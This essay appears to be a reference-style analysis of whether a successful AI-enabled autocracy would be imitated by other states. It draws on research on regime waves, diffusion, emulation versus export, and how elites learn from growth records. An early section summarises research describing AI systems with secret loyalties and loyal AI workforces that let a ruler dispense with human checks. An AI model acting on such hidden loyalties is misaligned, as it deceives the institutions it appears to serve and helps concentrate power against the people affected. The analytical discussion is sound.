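# Would other countries copy a successful AI autocracy? Emulation, export and the evidence for contagion

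## AI-enabled autocracy and the question of imitation

An AI-enabled autocracy is an autocracy that relies substantially on artificial intelligence to hold power, for instance for surveillance, coercion, administration or propaganda. No country fully fits that description yet, though several governments already use AI for some of these purposes. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI worry about what such a regime could do to its own population. They also have reason to ask whether other countries would copy it, since leaders elsewhere might decide to build their own if the regime lasted and its country prospered. Political scientists have studied for decades how regimes spread from country to country, and their work is the closest available evidence on this question.

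A regime is the set of rules that decide who holds power in a country and what limits them. It is distinct from a government or a policy, so a country can change presidents or buy ten thousand surveillance cameras without changing its regime. An autocracy is a regime in which citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Many autocracies still hold elections, so the V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that collects ratings from about 4,200 scholars and other experts, divides them into two types. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the institute's yearly survey, calls an autocracy closed if it has no multiparty elections for the executive, and electoral if it has such elections but falls short on fairness at the polls and on freedom of expression and association.

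The word "substantially" in the definition leaves room for judgement. One rough test is to imagine the AI switched off. The regime is an AI-enabled autocracy if its rulers would then fall or have to start sharing power again, and an ordinary autocracy with modern equipment if the police would merely take longer to find a suspect.

### What AI could do for a ruler

The argument that AI changes the position of rulers starts from the fact that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study of how small groups might seize power. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and a workforce has to produce something the state can tax. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak or strike, so a ruler has to keep at least some of them content. AI systems that could do the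 same jobs and obeyed one person would remove that need.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write chiefly about coups, including coups in established democracies, but they hold that the danger exists under any political system. They name three risk factors:

- An AI workforce could be loyal to the head of an institution and to nobody else.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties, so that they seem to serve an army or a ministry while in fact working for someone outside it.
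- A few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

AI would probably help a dictator already in office most by providing a loyal workforce. Drones and robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot at a crowd. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and with cheap AI labour a ruler could watch far more of the population and enforce existing laws selectively against opponents. The same systems could censor the press and write propaganda. Strikes would lose their force once machines could do the strikers' work. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to care whether ordinary taxpayers prospered, a problem already familiar in countries that depend on oil. Eventually the ruler could do without even the allies who helped at the start.

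Secret loyalties in AI systems threaten a ruler as much as they help one. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might plant them, though it considers the leaders of AI projects a greater risk. A dictator who bought AI for the security services from another state would have to wonder whom it obeyed, a worry that doesn't arise when copying a foreign law or party structure. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar similarly writes that people who want power may hesitate to rely on AI if they fear it will turn on them.

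A full AI-enabled autocracy requires AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. Surveillance and censorship require less advanced AI, so a regime could come to depend on AI well before its rulers could do without an army.

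### The nearest present cases

An exemplar is a country whose regime or practice others might copy. In the argument for contagion, it is a country where AI has visibly secured the rulers' position and where things have gone well since. China comes closest. Nord and colleagues class it as a closed autocracy, it has strong AI developers of its own, and its government uses AI in policing and censorship. But the Communist Party still governs through millions of officials, police officers and soldiers, and it had ruled for more than sixty years before the current generation of AI systems existed. Foreign admirers can therefore credit its survival to many things besides AI.

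Other candidates fall short in similar ways. The United Arab Emirates, also a closed autocracy, is rich and has invested heavily in AI, but its ruling families and oil wealth predate that investment. Singapore, which V-Dem places among the electoral autocracies, is prosperous and well administered, but it was so long before AI could have helped. In *Democracy's Third Wave*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1991) noted that in 1990 Singapore was already a high-income country and the only one, oil exporters aside, without a democratic system. Russia, another electoral autocracy, has consolidated autocratic rule largely by older means.

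V-Dem's ratings measure elections, liberties and checks on the executive, so they do not show which of these four governments relies on AI the most. But in all four, the rulers still depend on soldiers and officials whom AI has not replaced. Any evidence about copying therefore has to come from regimes and practices that only partly resemble the hypothetical AI autocracy.

### Waves of democracy and autocracy

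Regime changes cluster in time. Political scientists call a cluster a wave when the changes run in the same direction within a limited period, whatever the cause. In the best-known account, Huntington's, a long first wave of democratization began in the 1820s and had produced some 29 democracies by 1926. Mussolini's rise to power in 1922 began a reverse wave, which left only 12 by 1942. The Allied victory in the Second World War started a second wave, which raised the number to 36 in 1962, and a second reverse wave reduced it to 30 by 1975. The third wave of democratization began in 1974, and at least 30 countries had joined it by 1990.

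Huntington thought that countries changed regime partly because they followed the example of others. He called this effect "snowballing" when democracy spread, and he listed "reverse snowballing" among seven factors behind the two reverse waves, alongside economic crisis, political polarization and foreign conquest. If a great power turned authoritarian, he wrote, would-be despots elsewhere might hear the message "You too can go back into business." He also mentioned a possible new form of autocracy, an "electronic dictatorship" in which rulers would use sophisticated technology to manipulate information and the media, though he did not think it very probable.

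He also argued that democratization in countries A and B gives country C no reason to follow unless C has the conditions that favoured the change in A and B. If the same holds for autocracy, countries would copy a successful AI dictatorship mainly where democracy was already weak or absent.

A wave of countries becoming autocratic is, by itself, poor evidence of copying. The dates and size of waves depend on how democracy is measured, and scholars disagree about what causes them. Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave*, ran 1,000 simulations of the political history of all independent states from 1789 to 2023, keeping the underlying process the same throughout. Waves appeared about as often as in the historical record, and a decline in democracy like the present one was rare but not implausible. A run of new autocracies after an AI-enabled one succeeded could therefore be an ordinary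 fluctuation, even if AI-enabled autocracy had no special appeal. The simulations include regional and global contagion, however, so they do not show that waves would occur without influence between countries.

The world is already well into such a swing. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though some countries are so close to the line that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The 92 autocracies, 35 closed and 57 electoral, are home to 74% of the world's people. They also count 44 countries as autocratizing, which means becoming substantially less democratic from any starting point, up from 12 in 2005. Only 18 are moving the other way. The 44 include some of the 92 autocracies as well as democracies such as Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

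Researchers disagree about how severe the current wave of autocratization is. Nord and colleagues call it worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. Our World in Data (2022) finds that the leading measures of democracy all show a substantial decline, but calls it uncertain and limited. Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, has observed that today's autocratization is much slower than the twentieth century's and usually less violent.

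A successful AI autocracy would have many potential imitators. In some 90 countries, rulers could adopt its methods without overthrowing a democracy, since they would only be adding new tools to the power they already hold. But dozens of countries are becoming more autocratic without an AI autocracy to copy, so if one succeeded, it would be hard to tell later which of them had imitated it.

### Why copying matters for long-term risk

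An existential catastrophe is usually defined as an event that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Philosophers still argue over the wording. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks, for example, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. An existential risk factor raises the chance of such a catastrophe without itself being one. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) for the concept. Writers on the subject usually class an AI autocracy in a single country as a risk factor. It could be a disaster for the people who live there and still leave the rest of humanity free to do better.

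Lock-in could turn an AI-enabled autocracy into an existential catastrophe. A state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, is locked in when it is so secure that it persists for an extremely long time and later generations cannot realistically undo it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that Ord treats a locked-in dystopia as an existential catastrophe in its own right, provided that it is global and lasting.

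80,000 Hours argues that for totalitarian rule to ruin the whole future, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, come to dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself. It thinks this is unlikely. To entrench itself, the regime would have to overcome foreign competition, domestic resistance and the change that follows a leader's death, all of which have ended or transformed such regimes before. AI might deal with the domestic obstacles, since automated surveillance could catch resistance early and an AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator had died. Foreign competition is harder for a regime to remove from inside one country.

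In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan described a dilemma over succession that totalitarian rulers face when they share the world with freer states. They can expose potential successors to outside influences, which weaken belief in the system, or shut those influences out and fall dangerously behind their rivals. Each country that copied an AI autocracy would shrink the free world and so ease the dilemma.

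Caplan's own fear, however, was world government, which copying does not produce. Twenty AI autocracies might arm against each other, steal each other's secrets and sometimes go to war, so some foreign pressure would remain. But people would have fewer countries with different rules to compare with their own or flee to. It is far from obvious whether a world of rival AI dictatorships would be more stable than a single AI dictatorship in a mostly free world, but it would have fewer societies left from which a recovery could start.

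Copying is also only one way a disaster in one country could become a wider one. A country with a large enough lead in AI might dominate the others by force or threat. Hadshar points out that seizing one government, even the most powerful, would not yet give anyone control of all the important decisions about the future, though it could be a large step towards it. 80,000 Hours goes further and suggests that a totalitarian takeover of one great power, lasting indefinitely, may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. If so, imitation matters most when the country being copied is a middling power, because a superpower could do much of the damage without being copied.

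### The question

The question of imitation is whether other countries would copy an AI-enabled autocracy if one came about and visibly succeeded. The likelihood of such a success is a separate question.

The question of imitation is also about elites, such as presidents, generals, party leaders and perhaps the heads of AI companies. Huntington observed that, apart from cases of foreign intervention, people in or near power have brought about almost every transition from democracy to authoritarian rule. Voters and revolutionary crowds have done so once or twice at most. He thought that even the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe mainly influenced rulers when its effects spread abroad. Mobutu Sese Seko, the president of Zaire, reacted with horror to television pictures of the execution of his friend Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator. A few months later he announced that he would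 let two other parties compete in elections.

Finally, the question concerns the added effect of the example. Cheap and capable AI might tempt rulers everywhere, whether or not anybody had gone first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 countries in 100 would become AI-enabled autocracies within two decades if the technology were available but no exemplar stood out, and that 26 would do so if they had watched one succeed. Contagion is the difference between the two probabilities:

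contagion = P(adoption | technology and successful exemplar) − P(adoption | technology alone)

Here the difference is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, or six countries in a hundred. An observer who counted only the new autocracies would see 26 and might blame the exemplar for all of them. Even among the six, some leaders might have yielded to threats or accepted subsidised equipment. Those would be cases of pressure or export, whereas emulation is a free choice to copy. A leader who adopts only the cameras, and leaves the rules about who holds power unchanged, has not copied the regime.

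## Telling emulation apart from export, pressure and coincidence

Suppose a government begins to use AI to track its opponents five years after another government did. Its leaders may have studied the earlier case and liked it. Or they may have accepted a subsidised system, given in to a powerful neighbour, or taken no interest in the other country. In each case, the police in both countries would end up with much the same software.

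Two counterfactual questions separate most of the possibilities. The first is whether the later government would have acted the same way if the earlier one had never done so. If it would have, nothing spread between them; otherwise the case is diffusion, in which one country's choice of a practice or regime influences another's, by any route. The second is whether the later government would still have followed without any offer or threat from the earlier one. If so, this is emulation by the adopter, the country that takes up the practice.

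### Seven routes to the same result

The table applies both questions to two invented countries. Country A runs a successful AI system for policing dissent, and some years later country B has one too.

| Route | How B comes to resemble A | Did A influence B? | Did B copy by choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A threatens B until its rulers adopt the system | Yes | No |
| Inducement | A offers loans or arms to governments that adopt it | Yes | No |
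| Active promotion | A advertises the system and trains B's officials to run it | Yes | Sometimes |
| Learning | B's rulers judge that the system works for A and would work for them | Yes | Yes |
| Admiration | B's rulers look up to A and want to be like it | Yes | Yes |
| Common shock | The same outside event moves A and B separately | No | No copying |
| Independent invention | B's officials find the same answer to a problem of their own | No | No copying |

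Export is a deliberate effort by the exemplar to spread its regime or its tools through coercion, inducement or active promotion, including by force, payment, training or sale. A single deal can involve both export and emulation, because export describes what the exemplar does and emulation describes why the other country acts.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky lists coercion and inducement alongside emulation as ways that regimes spread. The first two depend on one country's power over another, and the evidence that they work is mixed. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012), a survey of research on how policies spread, reports an estimate that the prospect of joining the European Union explains about 40% of the differences in regulatory quality among post-communist countries. But other studies found no relation between World Bank loans and the pension reforms the Bank favoured, perhaps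 partly because lenders concentrate on the most reluctant governments. Gilardi adds that governments sometimes use pressure from foreign lenders to push through unpopular reforms they wanted anyway. A ruler who wanted AI policing could blame a foreign patron in the same way, and outsiders would then wrongly conclude that the ruler had been forced to adopt it.

A common shock is an outside cause, such as a depression or a cheap new technology, that changes several countries at once. It is easier to mistake for copying than independent invention is, because copying also makes countries change at around the same time. AI is a common shock. If the price of automated surveillance fell by 90% in three years, many governments would buy it in the fourth, and the country they seemed to copy might only have been the first that could afford it.

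### Interdependent but uncoordinated choices

Anthropologists faced this problem long before political scientists. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper comparing marriage laws across many societies and asked how independent the societies were of each other. If some had taken their customs from a common source, the researcher was counting copies of one original as separate evidence. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem. Gilardi notes that, until recently, researchers who compared countries mostly treated it as a nuisance to control for rather than studying it for its own sake.

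Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, suggest keeping the word diffusion for processes that show "a certain uncoordinated interdependence". The choices are interdependent because each government's decision depends partly on what others have already decided, and uncoordinated because the governments have no joint plan and nobody directs them. Ten dictators who each watch an eleventh and decide to follow fit the definition, but not if they have signed a treaty to install the same system or if the eleventh has threatened them with invasion.

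Many researchers use "diffusion" more loosely. Gilardi thinks pressure from above is not strictly diffusion, but covers coercion because so much of the literature does. The looser usage suits an AI autocracy, because a powerful one would probably threaten some countries and sell to others while a few copied it unprompted, and all three would add to its total effect. Emulation counts as diffusion under either definition.

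Gilardi, like Elkins and Simmons, treats diffusion as a process, not a result. Countries can grow alike without influencing each other, and influence can also make them less alike. Gilardi cites work by the political scientist Kurt Weyland on democratic uprisings, which lead some rulers elsewhere to make early concessions and others to crush their own opposition before it can rise up too. A successful AI autocracy might likewise influence a neighbouring democracy without being imitated, for example by alarming it into banning police use of facial recognition.

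Elkins and Simmons divide diffusion into adaptation and learning. In adaptation, one government's choice changes what others stand to gain or lose from a policy, and in learning it changes what they know. Tax competition is a standard case of adaptation. A country cuts its taxes because a rival has done so and investors might leave, whether or not its leaders think the rival's policy is wise. If AI made an autocracy's army or economy much stronger, its rivals could feel a similar pressure, and some might concentrate power to keep up. As long as the autocracy threatened nobody, this would still be emulation, but the rivals would be doing it reluctantly and might abandon it once they felt safe.

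### Why rulers copy

In 2010 the political scientist Thomas Ambrosio proposed an often-cited framework for authoritarian diffusion, in which effectiveness and appropriateness influence whether a practice spreads. A practice is effective if it seems to keep rulers in power. It becomes appropriate once enough other governments use it that a newcomer can do so without much shame or penalty. An AI autocracy that came through an economic crisis unshaken would look effective. If other governments kept trading with it and inviting its leaders to summits, its methods would come to look appropriate too. E-International Relations' *Authoritarian Difussion and the Failure of the “Colour Revolutions” to Spread* applies the framework to the popular protests that toppled several post-Soviet governments in the 2000s, and finds that diffusion among autocracies only partly explains why the protests spread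 no further.

Learning means copying something because one judges that it works, so it follows from effectiveness. Appropriateness fits admiration less closely, since a ruler can go along with a common practice without admiring anyone who follows it. Gilardi uses "emulation" only for adopting a practice because it seems proper, largely ignoring its results. That is narrower than the word's usual sense, which is voluntary copying.

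Election monitoring is one of Gilardi's examples. By 2006 international observers were monitoring more than 80% of elections in countries that were not consolidated democracies. The political scientist Susan Hyde argues that governments planning honest elections invited observers first, to prove their good faith and gain aid and investment. Refusing then began to look like an admission of guilt, so rulers who intended to cheat invited observers as well, even though effective monitoring would expose them.

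Admiration means copying a model out of respect for the country that provides it, and it is harder to trace than learning. Jakob Tolstrup, a specialist in authoritarian diffusion, argued in 2024 that admiration needs visible successes, and that autocracies have had plenty of these only since about the 2008 financial crisis (cited in Bader and Loughlin, *Soft power beyond liberal democracy*, 2026). There are also more autocracies now, with closer ties between them, which Tolstrup thinks favours both admiration and learning.

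Most of the research that Bader and Loughlin review suggests that autocrats in this century have copied each other more to stay in power than out of admiration, and few seem moved by ideas. The usual explanation is that no present autocracy offers a new ideology, as communism and fascism once did. Bader and Loughlin think the claim that self-interest matters more has not been tested enough outside a few regions. If it is right, other autocrats would copy an AI autocracy mainly for what it did for its rulers, and its official philosophy would hardly matter.

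Bader and Loughlin use "attraction" to cover both learning and admiration. They distinguish an autocracy's efforts to impress foreigners from how particular audiences abroad see the country, and they separate both from whether any government then behaves differently. Other writers on the subject tend to infer influence directly from the efforts to impress.

They argue that attraction is not necessary for diffusion, because governments also copy under threat or for money, and not sufficient, because rulers who like a foreign model still have to get it past ministries, courts, coalition partners and sometimes voters. Some Hungarian politicians warmed to Vladimir Putin's Russia, but the public's historical distrust of Russia limited what they could borrow. Part of Malaysia's elite promoted large infrastructure projects with China, but the country suspended and renegotiated some of them after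 the 2018 election, amid public concern about debt and sovereignty. A poll in which foreigners approved of an AI autocracy would therefore be weak evidence that any of their governments was about to become one.

### Export and "autocracy promotion"

The term "autocracy promotion" can obscure the difference between exporting autocracy and setting an example. Nasibov (2025), in *Autocracy Goes Global*, describes four ways in which Russia affects regimes in the European Union's neighbourhood. It rescues autocrats in trouble, as when the military alliance it leads intervened in Kazakhstan during the unrest of January 2022. It resists democracy in countries such as Ukraine and Georgia, with measures ranging from trade embargoes to invasion. It also works through regional organisations and leads by example. Nasibov counts leading by example as a form of autocracy promotion, although others can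 follow Russia's example without any action on its part.

In 2016, Oisín Tansey, who studies international relations at King's College London, proposed a strict definition of autocracy promotion. Under it, an outside power promotes autocracy only if it clearly intends to strengthen autocracy as a form of regime and is motivated in significant part by an ideological commitment to autocracy itself. Arming a friendly dictator to keep a naval base would not qualify, nor would selling cameras for profit. Tansey objected that scholars had documented plenty of foreign help for sitting autocrats without showing that it amounted to a policy of spreading one type of regime. Tansey's *Authoritarian Sponsors* uses the word "sponsor" for a state that gives rhetorical and material help to anti-democratic forces abroad, which better describes what Russia did in Kazakhstan.

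By this standard, even the strongest autocracies seldom promote autocracy. According to the political science site Good Authority's summary of a special issue of the journal *Democratization*, Russia, China and Saudi Arabia do not explicitly promote autocracy, but they prefer stability to turmoil and try to suppress democratic movements near their borders. These efforts may have little effect. In *The limits of autocracy promotion*, Way (2015) found little evidence that Russian intervention had made post-Soviet countries less democratic than they would otherwise have been, though it had at times caused instability and secessionist conflict. The study predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

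A country can be an exemplar without intending to spread its system. The leaders of an AI autocracy might care only about their own safety, turn foreign delegations away, and still find other governments using their methods. A company that sold AI policing tools for profit could also spread them widely without caring how anyone was governed. Similar behaviour by several autocracies does not prove that they share a purpose. *Disentangling Authoritarianism and Illiberalism in the Context of the Global States System* warns against treating the term "authoritarian international" as more than a convenient description, because it is often unclear whether the regimes are acting together.

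### What governments copy

Researchers have used the idea of diffusion to study things as different as corporate tax rates, military coups and democracy itself. In the case of an AI autocracy, a government could copy any of four things:

- A tool is a piece of equipment or software, such as a camera network with facial recognition.
- A tactic or law is a way of using power, such as a statute that makes messaging companies hand over their users' data.
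- An institution is a lasting organisation or procedure, such as an agency that automatically scores the loyalty of officials.
- A regime, in the sense defined earlier, is the largest thing a government can copy.

Evidence that countries copy tools does not show that they copy laws, and evidence that they copy laws or institutions does not show that they copy the regime. Democracies also buy surveillance cameras. A government can pass a law and then leave it unused. Gilardi describes a study which found that labour rights grew stronger in countries that traded heavily with partners that already protected workers well, but more in law than in practice. Rulers who invited election observers and then rigged the vote copied a democratic institution but kept an autocratic regime. Even a copied constitution may not last. Portugal's constitution of 1822 drew heavily on the Spanish one of 1812, and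 the Portuguese king abolished it the following year.

How closely governments copy also depends on how specific the original is. Weyland distinguishes a principle, a general guideline that allows many designs, from a model, one specific design. Chile's private pension system was a model, and other Latin American governments adopted it without major changes. Universal health coverage was a principle, and it led to weaker and more varied reforms. "Use AI to secure the state" is only a principle. If foreign rulers took nothing more specific from an AI autocracy, their versions would differ so much that researchers might not recognise them as copies.

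AI could narrow the difference between copying a tool and copying a regime. A president who bought a loyal AI workforce of the kind described earlier would be changing the regime by importing equipment, regardless of the constitution. Evidence from camera sales cannot settle how likely that is, because no buyer so far has acquired anything that would let a ruler do without the army.

### Five hard cases

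Suppose a ruler tours the exemplar's capital, admires the police control room and asks to buy the same cameras. The seller is exporting, and the buyer is emulating by copying a tool. If the exemplar's state bank lends the money on easy terms, the deal also includes an inducement, and we need to know whether the ruler would have paid full price. A ruler who asked four countries for quotes and chose the cheapest would not be copying anyone in particular. Bader and Loughlin point out that China has demonstrated, marketed and financed surveillance technology and trained the people who operate it. China's part in such deals is hard to separate from the buyers' own motives because the deals are secret and because China rose while much of the world was becoming more authoritarian anyway.

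Suppose officials from a small autocracy attend a course at the exemplar's police academy and then draft a law much like one they studied there. The course is export. The law can still be emulation, because the trainers have no power to pass it and nobody has paid for it. But the officials may have gone on the course because their president had already decided on such a law, in which case they copied its wording but not its aim.

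An ally that depends on the exemplar for loans and gas might copy its internet controls to please it. Even if the exemplar has neither asked for this nor promised anything, this is closer to inducement than to emulation, because the ally acts in the hope of reward. If the exemplar later ran short of money, an ally that had copied only to please would probably let the controls lapse, whereas one that had found them useful would keep them. Until then, the ally's public statements would be a poor guide to its motives because, as Bader and Loughlin note, leaders praise foreign patrons for reasons of their own.

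In the fourth case, two states with little contact have riots over food prices in the same year, and both buy the same cheap AI system to identify the rioters. The riots and the low price explain both purchases, so this is a common shock. But the system may be cheap because an earlier AI autocracy ordered so much of it that manufacturers could cut their costs. That country would then have influenced both buyers through the market, which is adaptation in Elkins and Simmons's sense, even if neither buyer considered its politics.

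An elected party can also copy an autocrat's tactic, for instance by using AI to flood its opponents' supporters with false information about where to vote. As long as voters can still remove that party in a fair election, the country remains a democracy and shouldn't be counted as a new autocracy. But a series of such borrowings can turn a democracy into an autocracy, even if none of them looks like a change of regime on its own. Researchers who counted every borrowed tactic would therefore greatly overstate the spread of autocracy, though if they waited for the whole regime to change, they would record the copying late.

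### What a researcher has to show

To establish that one country emulated another, a researcher has to show that its leaders knew what the other country had done, acted later, and meant to copy it. The researcher also has to show that the two versions are similar in detail and that domestic causes don't explain the change just as well.

Knowledge is usually the easiest of these to document, but it proves the least. In 2012, during the Arab Spring, Nikolai Patrushev, the head of Russia's Security Council, flew to Algiers to meet his Algerian counterpart. *The Authoritarian International* (Hall 2023), a study of how post-Soviet regimes learn from each other, quotes the official account, in which the two men discussed "the prospects for the development of the situation" in the region. They may have traded advice on surviving protests or talked about arms sales. The lack of a meeting wouldn't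 rule out copying either, since officials can read about foreign methods in the press.

Timing can disprove a claim of copying but rarely proves one. Some governments have said they want to learn from China's development policies, and several African countries have set up special economic zones like those China made famous. Bader and Loughlin cite research suggesting that other development partners and international organisations may have proposed some of these policies before China had a major role in development. African elites have often drawn on Asian developmental states in general, not just China.

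A close match in the details is much stronger evidence, because coincidence seldom produces it. Gilardi's best example is a Venezuelan blacklist of tax havens, which Venezuela copied from Mexican legislation so literally that it referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. It even listed Venezuela, because the Mexican list had. Researchers now run plagiarism software on repressive laws to find shared passages. This kind of test works much better for laws than for AI, because two governments that buy the same commercial system will match in the details even if neither knows about the other's purchase.

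Motive is harder to establish. Statistical studies often rely on the number of countries that have already adopted a policy, but Gilardi notes that different researchers have interpreted much the same figure as a sign of social norms, of learning and of competition. Public praise is also weak evidence. Chinese media like to quote foreigners who admire the Communist Party and want to learn from it, so Bader and Loughlin advise caution with such statements. They recommend process tracing, reconstructing a decision step by step from archives, drafts and interviews with participants. Much of that material is out of reach in a secretive autocracy, so researchers may find no evidence of copying even where it happened.

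Many claims of emulation pass the other tests but fail because domestic politics better explains what happened. Bader and Loughlin cite the political scientist Aron Buzogány, who argues that Hungary's course since 2010 owes more to domestic politics than to diffusion from Russia, despite the growing resemblance between the two countries. Some of Nasibov's examples are open to the same objection. Putin handed the Russian presidency to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008 and took it back in 2012, and Nasibov holds that leaders in Armenia and Kazakhstan followed this example in seeking their own ways to keep power. They certainly knew about it, and they acted later. But any president near the end of a final term has reason to look for a way to stay, and Nasibov concedes that nobody copied the Russian arrangement exactly. Armenia's rulers moved the country to a parliamentary system instead, and a revolution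 followed in 2018. Without records of these leaders' reasoning, Russian influence is plausible but unproven.

Researchers also need to look at countries whose rulers knew about the exemplar but did not follow it. If they interview officials only in countries that did, they may well find that most of those officials studied it closely, but they won't learn whether officials elsewhere studied it just as closely and decided against it.

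## What counts as success, and how foreign elites learn from it

Officials who study a foreign regime closely and then decide against copying it may want something it has not achieved. An AI-enabled autocracy could succeed by making its country richer, keeping public order, building a powerful army or keeping its ruler in office. A regime can achieve some of these without the others. North Korea's ruling family has held power since the 1940s in a very poor country. Chile's military government, whose economic record still has admirers abroad, lost a plebiscite in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990.

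### Success for whom

A sitting autocrat probably cares most about the ruler's survival, since autocrats in this century seem to have copied each other mainly to stay in power. An elected leader has to face voters again within a few years, and so would usually care more about faster growth or less crime than about learning how to rule for life. But elected leaders who already plan to outstay their term limits have interests closer to the autocrat's.

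If the exemplar's ruler had replaced soldiers with machines, generals elsewhere might admire its weapons and envy its military budget, but they would also notice what had happened to their counterparts. Party bosses and police chiefs would notice the same about theirs. A would-be dictator needs the help of such people at the start, and they might refuse it to someone who had openly promised to follow a model that makes them dispensable. The better the exemplar worked for its ruler, the more it would alarm them. Some would still go along, perhaps because they expected to end up in charge themselves.

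Parties out of power face a similar choice between seeing the exemplar as proof that a movement like theirs can govern well without opposition and seeing it as a warning of what the present government could do to them before they gain power. Ordinary citizens would mostly notice living standards and safety. They seldom decide whether a country becomes an autocracy, but their opinion of the exemplar affects what an elected leader can get away with.

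### What outsiders can check

A ruler's survival is easy to observe and hard to fake, but it is weak evidence of success until many years have passed. Figures for 1875 to 1950 in *Online Appendix for Learning about Growth and Democracy* (Abramson and Montero 2020) imply that a typical ruling group had about an 86% chance of keeping power for another year. At that rate, 23% of ruling groups would last a decade without any special advantage. An AI autocrat who has held power for ten years might therefore just have been lucky, and many autocrats lasted longer than that before AI existed.

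Public order is harder to judge. Visitors can see that the streets are quiet, but not whether people are content or afraid, and the crime statistics come from the police. Foreigners can also see an army's drones on parade, but only a war would show how well they work. An AI autocracy would be unusually good at hiding its failures from foreigners, because the systems that censor the news at home would also keep much of it from leaving the country.

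Growth figures are less objective than they seem, because they usually come from the government that wants to look successful. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared them with satellite measurements of light at night. Places become brighter as their economies expand, and Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the lights are very hard to manipulate. Martinez used democracies to establish how much reported GDP normally rises when a country brightens by a given amount, then checked whether autocracies reported a larger rise for the same brightening.

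Martinez's study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and found that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% appears as 2.7%, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap. In an earlier draft, Martinez found that the gap was wider in years of low growth, before elections and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. That pattern makes manipulation a more likely cause than a technical difference in how autocracies use electricity.

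If the average applied to an AI autocracy that reported growth of 6% a year, the true rate would be about 4.4%. After ten years its economy would have grown by 54%, while the official figures would show 79%. Growth of 54% is still respectable, so exaggeration on this scale could make a good record look spectacular but could not make a failure look like a success. The average is also a poor guide to any one government, which might report accurately or exaggerate far more than most.

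Other economists have found problems with using night lights to measure growth. Roger's *Blinded by the Light?* shows that the relationship between lights and growth varies substantially from country to country, so assuming a single relationship can produce errors. Gibson notes that the older satellite series, which Martinez used, is blurred, uncalibrated and unable to register differences among the brightest places. These flaws make the 35% less certain, but they could account for all of it only if they distorted the figures for autocracies more than those for democracies, and did so most when governments had a motive to lie.

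Official figures can also mislead without any dishonesty. *How Much Should We Trust Developing Country GDP?* gives the example of Nigeria's 2013 GDP figure, which jumped by 89% overnight when statisticians revised their estimates. A similar revision raised Ghana's by 60% in 2010. Foreign governments have other ways to check, such as looking at their own customs records of imports from the exemplar or testing its AI systems themselves. A finance ministry might do this, but a president just back from a state visit might not.

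### Learning as calculation

Economists have modelled what foreign governments would conclude if they treated such records as data. Margaret Thatcher recalled two ministers from another country saying that they wanted to see how her rollback of socialism went because "if you succeed others will follow". *Learning the Wealth of Nations* (Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri, 2011) turned this idea into a statistical model of why countries adopted market-oriented policies after the Second World War.

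In the model, policymakers do not know how fast their country would grow on average under markets or under state intervention. They start with a guess about each, called a prior, and they also have a sense of how uncertain the guess is. Every year they see how all the other countries grew and which policies they followed, and revise their guesses by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. They then choose markets if

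expected growth under markets − expected growth under state intervention > political cost of markets

The political cost differs between countries and varies from year to year. Policymakers never try a policy merely to find out what it does.

In an October 2010 version of their paper, Buera and colleagues fitted the model to 133 countries from 1950 to 2001, and it correctly predicted almost 97% of the countries' policy choices. Policies changed in only about 2% of cases, so guessing that each country would keep last year's policy would have been right about 98% of the time. But that guess would have missed every change, while the model predicted 54% of them to within a year and 77% to within three years. The model lost more than two-thirds of its predictive power when the researchers held policymakers' beliefs fixed.

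Policymakers in the model learn much more from some countries than from others. In a 2008 version, Buera and colleagues estimated that policymakers gave data from a country 2,000 kilometres away almost 60% less weight than their own country's data, and that a shared official language raised the weight by about 35%. In one variant, a country with twice the income per head counted for 70% less than an equally rich one. Growth can therefore make a successful country less influential as an example. If it started out as rich as its neighbour, then grew by 6% a year while the neighbour grew by 2%, the income gap alone would cut the weight of its example by about half after ten years.

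Abramson and Montero (2020), in *Learning about Growth and Democracy*, adapted the model to regimes. Their elites choose between democracy and autocracy, and they want to keep power, so growth matters to them only because it affects their chance of doing so. In simplified form, with R for the regime:

log-odds of keeping power = a + b(R) × growth − c(R)

Here *a* is how secure the ruling group is to begin with and *b* is the effect of growth on its security, which can differ between the two regimes. The political cost *c* is zero under autocracy and can be positive or negative under democracy. Elites revise their estimates of growth under each regime from their own and other countries' records, giving more weight to nearer countries. They then pick the regime under which they expect to be safer.

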